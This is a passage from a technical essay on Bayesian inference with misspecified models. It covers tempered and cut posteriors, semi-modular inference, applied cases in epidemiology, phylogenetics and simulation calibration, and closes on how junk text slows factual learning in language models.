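*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that tempering hardly changes predictions in moderate to large samples, whether or not the model is correct. The theorem assumes that the posterior already concentrates around the same closest parameter for every η in the range considered, and that nearby parameters give similar forecasts. Every tempered forecast is then close to the forecast from the maximum likelihood estimate. The large improvements in the regression simulations don't contradict this result, because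 those simulations did not meet the first assumption.

In the simulations with uneven noise, the ordinary posterior was still spread over bad hypotheses while the tempered posterior approached the right curve, so their predictions differed. Once the ordinary posterior recovered, which took longer with more inputs, tempering made little further improvement. What counts as a moderate sample therefore depends on the model. McLatchie and colleagues themselves cite these simulations as evidence that tempering can help in small samples.

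The help desk meets the condition. After 100 hours, lowering η from 1 to 1/4 doubles the width of the interval for the mean. But the predicted variance of the next hour's calls rises only from 9.09 to 9.36, far below the true variance of 36. The forecast probability of an hour without calls rises from about 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 6,800, still far below the true 1 in 64.

The theorem also covers an η that falls as n increases, as long as ηn grows without limit. This condition excludes coarsened posteriors and the values that Bayesian cross-validation chose in Ray and colleagues' misspecified regression. McLatchie and colleagues note that their assumptions also fail for Bayesian neural networks, although researchers have seen effects of tempering in these networks.

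### One exponent does not move the target

Tempering multiplies the average log likelihood of every hypothesis by the same η, so it doesn't change which hypothesis has the highest average. In the original paired-bits example, hypothesis B gains 1.34 bits per pair on A. With η = 0.1 it gains 0.134 bits per pair, so the learner still rejects the copying rule, but only after ten times as many pairs.

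The same applies to a parameter shared by trusted and doubtful data. In the earlier example, 100 trusted observations averaged the true value of 0, and 900 doubtful ones averaged 1. With a flat prior, the posterior mean stays at 0.9 for every η, and only the standard deviation changes:

standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(1,000η)

η has to be about 0.005 to bring the true value within two standard deviations, which leaves the learner with an effective sample of five observations and a standard deviation of 0.45. The trusted observations alone would have given the right answer with a standard deviation of 0.1. Tempering can make this learner less confident, but it downweights the good data as much as the bad.

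### Losses that do move the target

To change the target, the analyst can replace the log loss itself. Jewson explains that log loss is sensitive to outliers because it grows without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero. One alternative comes from the β-divergence, also called the density power divergence. For a distribution f and a number β above 0, the loss on an observation x is

−f(x)^β ÷ β + (the integral of f^(1+β)) ÷ (1 + β)

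As β approaches 0, this ranks hypotheses as log loss does. A larger β limits the loss from any one surprising observation. If the model is normal with variance 1, the estimate of the mean μ is a weighted average in which an observation x has weight exp[−β(x − μ)²/2]. With β = 0.5, an observation 10 units from the centre has almost no weight, while one that is 1 unit away keeps 78% of its weight.

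The table shows the estimated mean for large samples with these proportions. Each group has a variance of 1, and the true value is 0.

| Trusted observations | Doubtful observations | Log loss, any η | β-divergence loss, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, centred on 0 | 10%, centred on 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90%, centred on 0 | 10%, centred on 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10%, centred on 0 | 90%, centred on 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

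The robust loss removes the effect of a few distant observations but hardly reduces a small bias. When most of the data are biased, it moves the estimate slightly further from the truth, because it gives less weight to observations that differ from most of the others.

Jewson notes that many such losses still recover the true parameter if the model is correct, though less precisely, but have a different target if it is wrong. That target is not always better. The help desk's Poisson model estimates the mean correctly at 9 calls under log loss. With the β-divergence loss and β = 0.5, its estimate would settle slightly below 8, because this loss gives little weight to very busy hours, even though they count toward the average.

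## Keeping a doubtful part from influencing a trusted one

Tempering a whole likelihood reduces the influence of good and doubtful data alike. An analyst who knows which part of a model is doubtful can instead stop that part from influencing the rest. Statisticians call this modular inference, and its basic tool is the cut posterior.

### Removing the feedback

In the standard two-module model, the trusted module has data Y₁ and the doubtful one has data Y₂. They share the parameter θ₁, and the doubtful module also has its own parameter, θ₂. The ordinary posterior, called the full posterior in this literature, is

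p(θ₁ | Y₁, Y₂) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂)

The first factor is proportional to p(θ₁ | Y₁) times the feedback, which averages the second module's likelihood over the prior for θ₂:

p(Y₂ | θ₁) = ∫ p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) p(θ₂ | θ₁) dθ₂

The cut posterior leaves the feedback out:

p(θ₁ | Y₁) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂)

The learner's beliefs about θ₁ still affect its conclusions about θ₂, but Y₂ no longer affects its beliefs about θ₁. To do this, an analyst can draw many values of θ₁ from the first module's posterior, fit the second module once for each value, and pool the results. Using many values instead of a single best estimate carries the uncertainty about θ₁ into the conclusions about θ₂.

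In the shared-mean example, where the true value is 0, the 900 doubtful observations pull the full posterior's mean to 0.9. The cut posterior uses only the 100 trusted observations, so it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The doubtful module has no parameter of its own here, so cutting discards its data.

If the doubtful module has its own parameter, cutting can improve the estimate of that parameter too. Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 good observations with a true mean of 0 and 1,000 observations with a bias of 1. The model included the bias, but its prior on the bias had a standard deviation of only 0.1. The good observations averaged 0.06 and the biased ones 1.04. With these averages, the full posterior puts the mean at about 0.52 and the bias at 0.47, while the cut posterior puts them at 0.06 and 0.89.

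Cutting also lets the learner in the original paired-bits example discover the copying rule. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, by David Frazier and David Nott, allows the two modules to be factors of a single likelihood. The trusted module can then be the likelihood of the second bits given the first, with θ₁ as the choice between hypotheses A and B. Hypothesis A, which contains the copying rule, gains almost one bit per pair on this module, so the learner adopts A. But A also contains a bad forecast of the first bits, so the learner's loss on those bits rises from 1 bit per pair to 3.33.

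### Papillomavirus and cervical cancer

The standard applied case comes from Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, who simplified a 2008 study by Maucort-Boulch, Franceschi and Plummer. About 20 "high-risk" types of human papillomavirus cause cervical cancer. The data cover women aged 55 to 64 in 13 countries, with infection rates from surveys and cancer cases from registries. The model has three parts:

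- The number of infected women in each survey follows a binomial distribution that depends on the country's prevalence.
- The number of cancer cases follows a Poisson distribution that depends on the country's cancer rate.
- The logarithm of the cancer rate is a + b × prevalence, with the same a and b for every country.

Plummer regarded the last assumption as speculative, so he cut the feedback from the cancer data to the prevalences. The cut and full posteriors for the slope b barely overlapped, and the full posterior put more weight on steeper slopes. A difference of this size matters because a rise of 10 percentage points in prevalence multiplies the cancer rate by 2.7 if the slope is 10 and by 7.4 if it is 20.

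Feedback can be this strong because cancer counts may be far more precise than surveys. Suppose a survey finds 10 infections among 100 women, so its standard error is 3 percentage points, and the registry records 400 cancers. If the slope is 15 and the line is exactly right, the cancer count determines the prevalence to within about 0.3 points. The full model therefore moves the country's estimated prevalence almost to the value that puts it on the line, and that value is wrong if the line is wrong. In the real data, Jacob and colleagues found that the full posterior for prevalence matched the surveys in some countries but not in others.

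Jacob and colleagues also compared predictions. A model already fitted to the cancer data predicted the surveys about 10 nats worse than one that was not. But given the surveys, the full model predicted the cancer counts about 109 nats better than the cut model. They still recommend the cut posterior for interpreting the parameters, because the surveys define "prevalence". The full model predicts cancer better partly because it can change the prevalences to fit the cancer data.

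Neither comparison shows which slope is right. A cut model draws each prevalence from the survey alone, and random error in a predictor such as prevalence tends to flatten the fitted slope. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, call this dilution and note that it affects cut models. The shallower slope may therefore be partly a side effect of cutting.

A simulation that Jacob and colleagues took from Zigler gives clearer evidence, because the true treatment effect is known. Six characteristics of 1,000 people influenced who received a treatment, and the treatment had no effect on the outcome. The first module correctly described each person's probability of treatment. The second compared outcomes among people with similar probabilities, but misspecified how the characteristics affected the outcome. The cut posterior put the treatment effect close to zero. The full posterior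 put more probability on a negative effect, because the treatment probabilities had been adjusted to fit the outcomes.

### When cutting improves accuracy

Frazier and Nott analyze what they call gross misspecification, where the first module is correct but no value of θ₂ makes the second module correct. They prove that the cut posterior concentrates on the true θ₁ as the data grow. The full posterior concentrates on the full model's pseudo-true value of θ₁, and if that differs from the true value, the full posterior's probability near the true value goes to zero.

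Mild misspecification is modelled as an error in the second module that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This mathematical device keeps the bias comparable to the sampling error, so no test can reliably detect it even in a large sample. The cut posterior's estimate of θ₁ then has no bias in the limit, but it has a larger variance than the full posterior's estimate, which has some bias.

The full posterior is therefore more accurate if the bias is small enough, but it can still be badly overconfident. In the shared-mean example with a bias of 0.1, its "95%" interval contains the true value only about 19% of the time. Frazier and Nott prove that under mild misspecification, only the cut posterior's intervals for θ₁ have the right coverage. Both posteriors can be biased about θ₂, because θ₂ belongs to the misspecified module.

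One of their simulations shows how an unusual group can distort an estimate of measurement noise. The model assumes that the true averages of 100 groups follow a normal distribution centred on zero, but one group lies far outside it. The full model can partly explain that group's distance from zero by inflating the estimate of the noise within the group. The cut posterior estimates the noise only from differences between measurements in the same group. The table gives the average squared error of the noise estimate for that group, multiplied by 100.

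| Measurements per group | True average of the unusual group | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The other group averages have a standard deviation of 1. When the unusual group is at 10, the full posterior's error is more than 800 times the cut posterior's, but at 2.5 the full posterior's error is slightly smaller. The last column uses a compromise between the full and cut posteriors.

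### Choosing how much influence to allow

Carmona and Nicholls introduced semi-modular inference, which limits feedback without necessarily removing it. It has two stages:

1. Learn θ₁ from both modules, but raise the doubtful module's likelihood to a power γ between 0 and 1. This stage uses a temporary copy of θ₂.
2. Discard the copy and learn θ₂ from Y₂ at full strength, given θ₁.

Setting γ = 0 gives the cut posterior and γ = 1 gives the full posterior. Unlike a power applied to the whole likelihood, γ changes where the posterior settles. In the shared-mean example, the posterior mean is

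900γ ÷ (100 + 900γ)

which is 0.08 for γ = 0.01 and 0.47 for γ = 0.1. Even a tenth of the normal influence moves the estimate almost halfway to the doubtful average, because there are so many doubtful observations.

Carmona and Nicholls choose the γ that gives the best expected log score on new data. They estimate this score for a grid of values, using cross-validation or an approximation that takes less computation. If the model is correct and the data are informative, the chosen value should be close to 1.

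They tested the method on 25 reliable observations with a standard deviation of 2 and 50 biased observations with a standard deviation of 1 and a bias of 1. The prior for the bias was again too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.5. We calculate from these settings that the expected squared error for the mean is about 0.20 for the full posterior, 0.16 for the cut posterior, and 0.14 for the best compromise, which has γ near 0.03. In 36% of 1,000 simulated data sets, the γ that predicted best was strictly between 0 and 1.

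For the papillomavirus data, the cut posterior predicted the surveys best and the full posterior predicted the cancer counts best, so the choice of γ depends on which predictions matter to the analyst.

Frazier and Nott propose a different compromise, aimed at accurate parameters instead of accurate predictions. They average the cut and full posteriors for θ₁. For a single parameter, the weight on the full posterior is

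(cut variance − full variance) ÷ (difference between the two means)²

with a maximum of 1. A large difference between the means suggests that the full posterior is badly biased, so its weight falls. The table applies this rule to the shared-mean example, with the trusted average still at 0.

| Average of the doubtful observations | Full posterior mean | Weight on full posterior | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|---|
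| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Frazier and Nott prove that, under certain conditions, a general version of this rule has an expected loss no higher than the cut posterior's for any size of mild bias. The simplest version of the theorem requires more than two parameters, so it does not cover the single mean in the table. If the misspecification is gross, the combined posterior approaches the cut posterior as the data grow. The combined posterior's intervals do not generally have the right coverage.

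The two methods of choosing the doubtful module's influence can disagree. Both pairs of researchers analysed data on whether farming in early Mesopotamia became less intensive as cities grew. The trusted module relates nitrogen in ancient grain to manuring, and the doubtful one relates manuring to settlement size. Using their predictive criterion, Carmona and Nicholls selected γ = 0.82, which gave odds of 117 to 1 that manuring declined with settlement size, compared with 5.5 to 1 under a full cut. Frazier and Nott's rule led to a full cut for the same effect, but for other parameters of the doubtful module it put a weight of between 0.2 and 1 on the full posterior.

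### More than two modules

Real models often have several doubtful parts. With 15 doubtful modules, there are 32,768 ways to choose which ones to cut. In *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, Frazier and Nott (2022) write that statisticians have not settled what counts as a module in a complex model. The paper describes an approach by Liu and Goudie, who split a model into two modules according to its data and then split those again as needed.

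*Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (Kock, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a separate influence parameter for each module. A copula model describes the distribution of each variable (its marginal) separately from how the variables move together (the copula). Here the analyst trusts the copula but doubts some of the marginals.

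To estimate the copula, the learner needs each observation's relative position within its variable. It can estimate this from a fitted distribution or from the observation's rank, which doesn't depend on the distribution's assumed shape. Suppose an observation is the 90th smallest of 99, which puts it at about 0.90, while the fitted distribution puts it at 0.80. If the fitted distribution has an influence of 0.5, the learner uses about 0.85, and if it has an influence of 0, the learner uses only the rank.

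In a simulation with two variables, the model was correct except for the second variable's distribution. Reducing that variable's influence improved the estimates of its distribution and of the copula, which describes the dependence between the variables. But it worsened the estimate of the first variable's distribution, which the model had specified correctly. The full posterior had underestimated the dependence, which limited how far the error could spread from the second variable to the first. Correcting the copula strengthened that link, so cutting feedback in one place can let more of an error spread elsewhere.

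Kock and colleagues also applied the method to daily stock market volatility and to the yields on AAA-rated and BBB-rated US bonds. They chose the influences by how well the fitted distributions matched the data, using a search method that predicts which settings are worth trying next. The chosen influences were 1.00 for volatility, 0.61 for AAA yields and 0.00 for BBB yields, with lower values for series the model fitted worse. The full posterior implied that volatility and yields depend on each other symmetrically. The cut and semi-modular posteriors implied a strong asymmetry, which was closer to the pattern in the raw data.

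Other extensions change the doubtful module's loss as well as its influence. Frazier and Nott's 2022 paper keeps the likelihood for the trusted module and gives the doubtful one a loss that covers only the features of interest. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) extends cutting to models with flexible functions, such as adjustments for confounding in causal studies.

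### Is a cut posterior a legitimate belief?

A cut posterior does not come from applying Bayes' rule to one joint model. Plummer concedes that it cannot represent the coherent beliefs of any one person. He suggests that it may represent a consensus between two people who see different data and exchange only summaries, as scientists often do.

Carmona and Nicholls reply within the framework of Bissiri and colleagues, where a learner may update on a loss other than log loss. The cut posterior corresponds to the loss

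−log p(Y₁ | θ₁) − log p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) + log p(Y₂ | θ₁)

The last term cancels the feedback. Carmona and Nicholls prove that a learner using this loss reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, and that the same holds for semi-modular inference with a fixed γ. This answers the incoherence objection, but it does not show that the loss is a good one. The objection is also weaker when the joint model is known to be wrong, because the full posterior then does not give the probability that a hypothesis is true.

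### The difficulty of computing it

The term p(Y₂ | θ₁) also causes a practical problem because it is an integral over θ₂ that rarely has a closed form. Standard simulation methods can sample from a full posterior without calculating this integral, but generally not from a cut posterior.

The statistical program OpenBUGS offers a "cut" function that does not account for this difficulty. When Plummer ran it on the papillomavirus data with three different sampling methods, he got three different posteriors for the slope. Two parallel runs of each method agreed, so a standard convergence check did not detect the problem. The program's default method did not come closest to the correct answer.

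Plummer obtained the correct answer by drawing 1,000 sets of prevalences from the survey module and fitting the cancer module to each. He also proposed an approximation that moves between successive sets of prevalences in small steps, and its results stabilized at between 64 and 128 steps. Carmona and Nicholls use a similar nested procedure for semi-modular inference and estimate that it typically takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary Bayesian inference. The main difficulty is therefore the amount of computation, provided the analyst avoids the faulty shortcut.

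### Knowing which part to trust

Cutting's most serious limitation is that the analyst must know which module is sound. As a partial remedy, Jacob and colleagues first find which posterior for θ₁ best predicts Y₁, then choose among the joint posteriors that keep it. In all the two-module examples described here, their method favoured cutting.

But this procedure assumes that the first module gives θ₁ its intended meaning, as they acknowledge. In the shared-mean example, it would select the 100 trusted observations because they predict one another better than the doubtful ones predict them. It would make the same choice if the trusted observations were the biased ones and the true mean were 1. The cut posterior's mean would be ten standard deviations from the truth, while the full posterior's mean of 0.9 would be 0.1 away. The analyst can see from the data that the two sources conflict, but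 needs outside knowledge, such as a calibration record for the instruments, to decide which one to trust.

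## Reported cases from scientific data analysis

In the papillomavirus analysis, the slope changed when Plummer disconnected the suspect part of the model, which was a sign of trouble. Scientists often don't know which part to disconnect, but they can still repeat an analysis on half the data, on a different range of inputs or with another standard assumption, and check whether the result changes by more than its stated uncertainty.

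### Evolutionary trees with too much support

Biologists infer evolutionary trees from differences between species' DNA or protein sequences. A tree shows which species share more recent ancestors, and an evolutionary model describes how sequences change along its branches. Biologists usually care about the tree and know that the model is simplified. The Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest in common use, assumes that each DNA letter changes into any other at the same rate. In its basic form, it also assumes that this rate is the same at every site in the sequence.

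Bayesian analyses of evolutionary relationships often give a single evolutionary tree almost all the probability. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) notes that the first such analysis, of five great ape species, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites. That tree was biologically reasonable, but other analyses have strongly supported conflicting trees for a single set of species, depending on the evolutionary model or on whether the researchers used DNA or the proteins it encodes.

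In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) measured such conflicts in 10,605 sites of mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. For each analysis, they found the set of most probable trees that together had 99% of the posterior probability, then calculated how much probability pairs of these sets shared. The GTR model is more flexible than Jukes–Cantor and lets rates vary between sites. The "mixed" model is more flexible still. The last column shows 80% confidence intervals for a remedy described below.

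| Analyses compared | Overlap, ordinary posterior | Overlap, bagged posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Jukes–Cantor and GTR, all sites | 0% | 38–51% |
| GTR and mixed, all sites | 99% | 79–89% |
| Jukes–Cantor, two halves of the data | 0% | 21–32% |
| GTR, two halves of the data | 38% | 36–44% |
| Protein model, two halves of the data | 0% | 0.3–1.5% |

Where the overlap is 0%, the two sets have no tree in common, so at least one of them leaves out the true tree. This assumes that the genes share one history, which they probably do because animals normally inherit mitochondrial DNA as a single unit.

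### Why long sequences make the problem worse

Yang and Zhu explain the effect with a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, one that it lands heads 40% of the time and the other that it does so 60% of the time. As with the 20% and 80% coins, the log odds follow a random walk, and their typical distance from zero grows like √n. A distance of 4.6, in natural logarithms, gives 99% confidence in one hypothesis regardless of the number of tosses, so moderate posteriors become rare as n grows. Both posteriors are between 1% and 99% in 27% of data sets with 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% of those with a million.

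If one hypothesis is slightly better, it eventually gets nearly all the probability, but Bayes' rule "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". Suppose a coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 42% and 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the 42% hypothesis leads by an average of 7.4 in log odds, with a standard deviation of 11.5. The 60% hypothesis gets more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of this exceeds 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

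This does not happen when the hypotheses are 40% and 42%. They make nearly the same forecasts, so their losses rise and fall together and chance has little effect on the difference. In the paired-bits example, hypotheses A and D made the same mistake about the first bit, so it cancelled completely. When trees share a wrong evolutionary model, the mistake does not cancel in general, because it can favour different trees at different sites.

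Yang and Zhu simulated data for four species that split from a common ancestor at the same moment, so the data contained no evidence for grouping any two of them together. Some sites changed faster than others, but the analysis used the Jukes–Cantor model, which assumes that all sites change at the same rate. Each of the three possible trees fitted best with an internal branch, representing a period of shared ancestry, of about 0.010 changes per site, although the true length was zero. This is probably because fast sites often change in several species independently, and the model attributes some of these coincidences to common ancestry. Because of this false branch, the three trees make different predictions, and in long sequences one of them gets nearly all the probability, but which one is a matter of chance.

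The same error did less damage in a simulation with three species and a constant rate of change over time. The best-fitting internal branch length was still zero, so all three trees described the same distribution. The posterior still varied between data sets but did not cluster at 0 and 1, and a biologist could see from the estimated branch length that the tree was unresolved.

In a more realistic test, Yang and Zhu simulated data for four species whose true tree had an internal branch of 0.002 changes per site. They again let rates vary but analysed the data as if rates were constant, using 1,000 data sets for each length.

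| Sites | True tree below 1% probability | A wrong tree above 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of data sets | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

The worst length tested was close to that of the whale data. The dangerous range depends on the branch lengths and on the error in the evolutionary model, so it will differ between groups of species.

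The probabilities may also be high if neighbouring sites evolve together, since the model would then count the same evidence several times. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause, because noncoding DNA tends to produce even more extreme posteriors, although its sites probably evolve more independently than sites in genes.

### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller's remedy, the bagged posterior, is an average of the posteriors from about 100 new data sets drawn with replacement from the original sites. When two models fit equally well, the bagged probability of each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples, instead of going to 0 or 1. It approaches 1/2 if the resampled data sets are sufficiently smaller than the original.

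For the whales, bagging removed most of the outright contradictions between evolutionary models. However, it is less decisive, requires computing about 100 posteriors, and does not correct the evolutionary model. Results from the two halves of the protein data still barely overlapped, and the bagged protein analysis gave only 0.3% of its probability to the trees that the most flexible DNA model preferred.

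Biologists also use the bootstrap with maximum likelihood. They resample the data many times, find the best tree for each resample, and count how often a group of species appears in those trees. In *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005) found that Bayesian probabilities on real protein data reached 100% for groups with bootstrap support of about 80%. This gap does not prove that the Bayesian probabilities are too high, because a bootstrap percentage is not the probability that a group is real.

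### The efficiency of a machine with friction

Scientists often estimate physical constants by adjusting a computer simulation until it matches observations. O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows how this can go wrong with an artificial example, which he and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir studied at length. A machine turns effort into work. The simulation ignores friction:

work = β × effort

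The constant β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and its true value is 0.65. In reality,

work = 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort)

At an effort of 4, the machine therefore produces about 2.17 units of work, while the simulation with the true β predicts 2.6. The table shows estimates of β from noisy observations, with posterior standard deviations in brackets.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
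|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

The estimates converge to a pseudo-true value that depends on the range of effort. When effort ranges from 2 to 6, the true efficiency is about 5 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and 17 after 91. An engineer who did not know the true value could notice the problem by comparing ranges. With 91 observations each, the estimates from the lowest and highest ranges differ by 0.083, almost four times the standard error of the difference. The error is harder to see within one range, because the curve is slight and takes a lot of data to detect.

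Choosing a better range is not always possible. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. With observations from times 0.1 to 1, the estimated initial heating rate is 10.6, close to the true 10, but the estimated peak time is 5.0 instead of the true 2.24. Using observations from 0.4 to 4 improves the estimated peak time to 2.5 but worsens the estimated heating rate to 12.8.

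*Multiple constraints in inverse problems* (Wutzler, 2016) considers models fitted to several data streams with very different numbers of records. If scientists ignore the model's error, the parameters shift to match the stream with the most records, and the posterior understates the uncertainty. The same thing happened with the two scales, where a thousand biased readings had more influence than ten good ones.

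### What a discrepancy term can repair

Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that scientists include the simulation's error in the model:

observed work = β × effort + δ(effort) + noise

The discrepancy δ is an unknown curve whose prior is a Gaussian process centred on zero. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves that usually favours smooth ones. The discrepancy is a more flexible version of the bias b that an analyst could add to doubtful observations in the shared-mean example.

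O'Hagan reports that the discrepancy term makes the posterior for β much wider and stops it from getting worse with more data. The term also corrects predictions within the observed range. With observations at efforts up to 4, the forecast at 1.5 becomes more accurate as data accumulate, but the forecast at 6 does not. The posterior for β also still misses the true value.

Every value of the efficiency β has a matching discrepancy δ that reproduces reality exactly. If β is 0.65, the discrepancy is −0.12 at an effort of 2 and −0.43 at an effort of 4. If β is 0.565, it is +0.05 and −0.09. Both pairs of β and δ predict the same work at every effort, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A prior on δ centred on zero tends to favour the smaller discrepancies, and therefore the wrong efficiency.

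An engineer who understands friction can use a more informative prior for the discrepancy δ. O'Hagan adds four conditions: δ is zero at zero effort, its slope there is also zero, and its slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The condition on the slope at zero is especially useful. The real curve's slope at that point is β plus the slope of δ, so if δ has zero slope there, β must be 0.65. Observations at low effort then help to identify β, because δ can't account for the curve's initial slope.

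This works only because the condition is true. If the machine also lost a fixed fraction of its work at every level of effort, the same prior would lead to a wrong estimate of its efficiency. Extrapolation also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has taken measurements. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues note in *Learning model discrepancy* (2020) that every simulator has some discrepancy even with the true parameters, so the need for outside knowledge is not limited to simple machines.

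### Cell types that multiply with the sample

The number of clusters a mixture model finds in gene activity measurements can have practical consequences because, as Chaumeny and colleagues note, precision medicine relies on identifying subtypes of disease.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the growth in the number of clusters that they had proved for unlimited data also appears in real data sets. They used measurements of 558 genes in 3,008 cells from the cortex and hippocampus of mice, and of 1,543 genes in 203 samples of human lung tissue. Both data sets included known types for comparison. They took logarithms of the measurements, put all the genes on the same scale, and fitted the model to random subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one.

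With 100 mouse cells, the posterior captured the known number of cell types. With more cells, it shifted to higher and higher numbers, although at any one sample size it appeared to have settled. The lung data showed the same pattern, and the smallest subsets gave the most accurate estimates. A biologist who analysed only the full data set would see a narrow posterior and no sign that a smaller sample would have given a different number.

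The model was wrong about the shape of the clusters. It assumed a normal distribution for each gene and no correlation between genes within a cluster. For the mouse data, this meant setting 155,403 correlations to zero. The assumption of no correlation is hard to correct because, with so many genes, estimating every correlation separately for each cluster is hardly feasible.

The rough count of bits used earlier may explain why sample size matters so much here. An extra cluster needs a weight, plus a mean and a variance for each of the 558 genes, which take about 3,700 bits to describe with 100 cells and 6,500 with 3,008. To be worth adding, the cluster must therefore improve the fit by about 37 bits per cell in the small sample, but by only about 2 in the full one. Two bits per cell is less than 0.004 bits per gene, so even a slight mismatch in shape can justify another cluster in the full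 sample.

Some of the growth may be real, since larger samples can reveal rare cell types that smaller ones miss. The "known" number also depends on how finely biologists divide the cells. Zeisel and colleagues, who published the mouse data in 2015, grouped them into nine major classes and 47 subclasses. Cai and colleagues also say they chose a simple model to illustrate their theorem and did not tailor it to these data. The simulations with known clusters are therefore better evidence that misspecification causes the growth. The gene data show that the reported number can change substantially within the range of sample sizes biologists use.

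### How often this happens

The whale and mouse analyses show that these problems can occur at ordinary sample sizes, but not how common they are. Scientists rarely know the true answer, and they are more likely to publish a striking contradiction than an analysis in which a wrong assumption did no harm. Researchers who want to demonstrate a remedy also have reason to choose data on which the usual method fails.

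*Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* describes an analysis of horsefly evolution in which the assumptions about how lineages branch did not quite match the data. Trees simulated from the fitted model differed slightly from the inferred trees in the relative lengths of their branches. This difference shows that one part of the model is wrong, but not whether the error changed the estimated dates. Most of the estimates passed calibration tests on simulated data, but such tests cannot measure the effect of the model's errors because they draw their data from the model itself.

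Huggins and Miller also examined four standard regression data sets, using an index that is close to zero when the model fits well. The index was 0.03 for a diabetes study, 0.62 for Boston house prices and 1.00 for California house prices. They could not calculate it for the fourth data set, on residential buildings. Four well-known data sets are too few to estimate how often misspecification occurs, but they suggest that its severity varies widely even when scientists use the same kind of model.

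*Fine-Scale Phylogenetic Discordance across the House Mouse Genome* reports a separate tree for each of 14,081 stretches of mouse DNA. In 84.9% of the stretches, one tree had a probability of at least 0.9. To see whether the true trees might be unresolved, as in Yang and Zhu's simulation of simultaneous splits, the researchers tested whether each internal branch was longer than zero. The test failed to show this for only 247 stretches, or 1.8%. Unresolved trees therefore seem to explain little of the strong support, provided the evolutionary models are adequate. The researchers reduced the risk of error by choosing the best-fitting model for each stretch, but a wrong model can create an internal branch that does not exist, and this test would count that branch as real.

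## Experiments with neural networks

A large neural network can represent almost any function, so it is rarely misspecified in the strict sense. But its size, training time and data are limited, and a pattern that it could represent may still be too hard to fit. Training usually minimizes one total loss over all the data, so examples that are hard to fit can take capacity or training time away from a regularity that the network would have learned easily if trained on that regularity alone.

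### Useful facts in junk text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training lowers its average log loss over all the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge such a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers, so a model could learn these facts only by memorizing them. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

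Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. The main kind of junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, too many for the network to learn much about any of them. The table compares the useful knowledge stored with the amount stored after 100 exposures without junk.

| Junk text | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
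|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 2 times less |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | Unchanged |

The junk caused the loss in the first row mainly by slowing learning. The network had not run out of space, because it stored far less than its size allows. More exposures made up most of the difference, but the 1,000-exposure run took 80 times as much training as the run without junk and still stored slightly less.

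The mark in the last two rows is a special token at the start of every useful biography. It does not indicate to the network which text is valuable. Without the token, useful and junk biographies have the same format, and the network can distinguish them only by the names. The token probably helps because the network can learn to treat the two sources differently before it has learned any of the names.

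Web addresses can play the same role in ordinary training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each document's address at its start improved later performance on other tasks. Experiments with scrambled addresses helped to show that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden structure from a short prompt. With longer prompts, the two did about equally well.

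### When a fact is not worth its space

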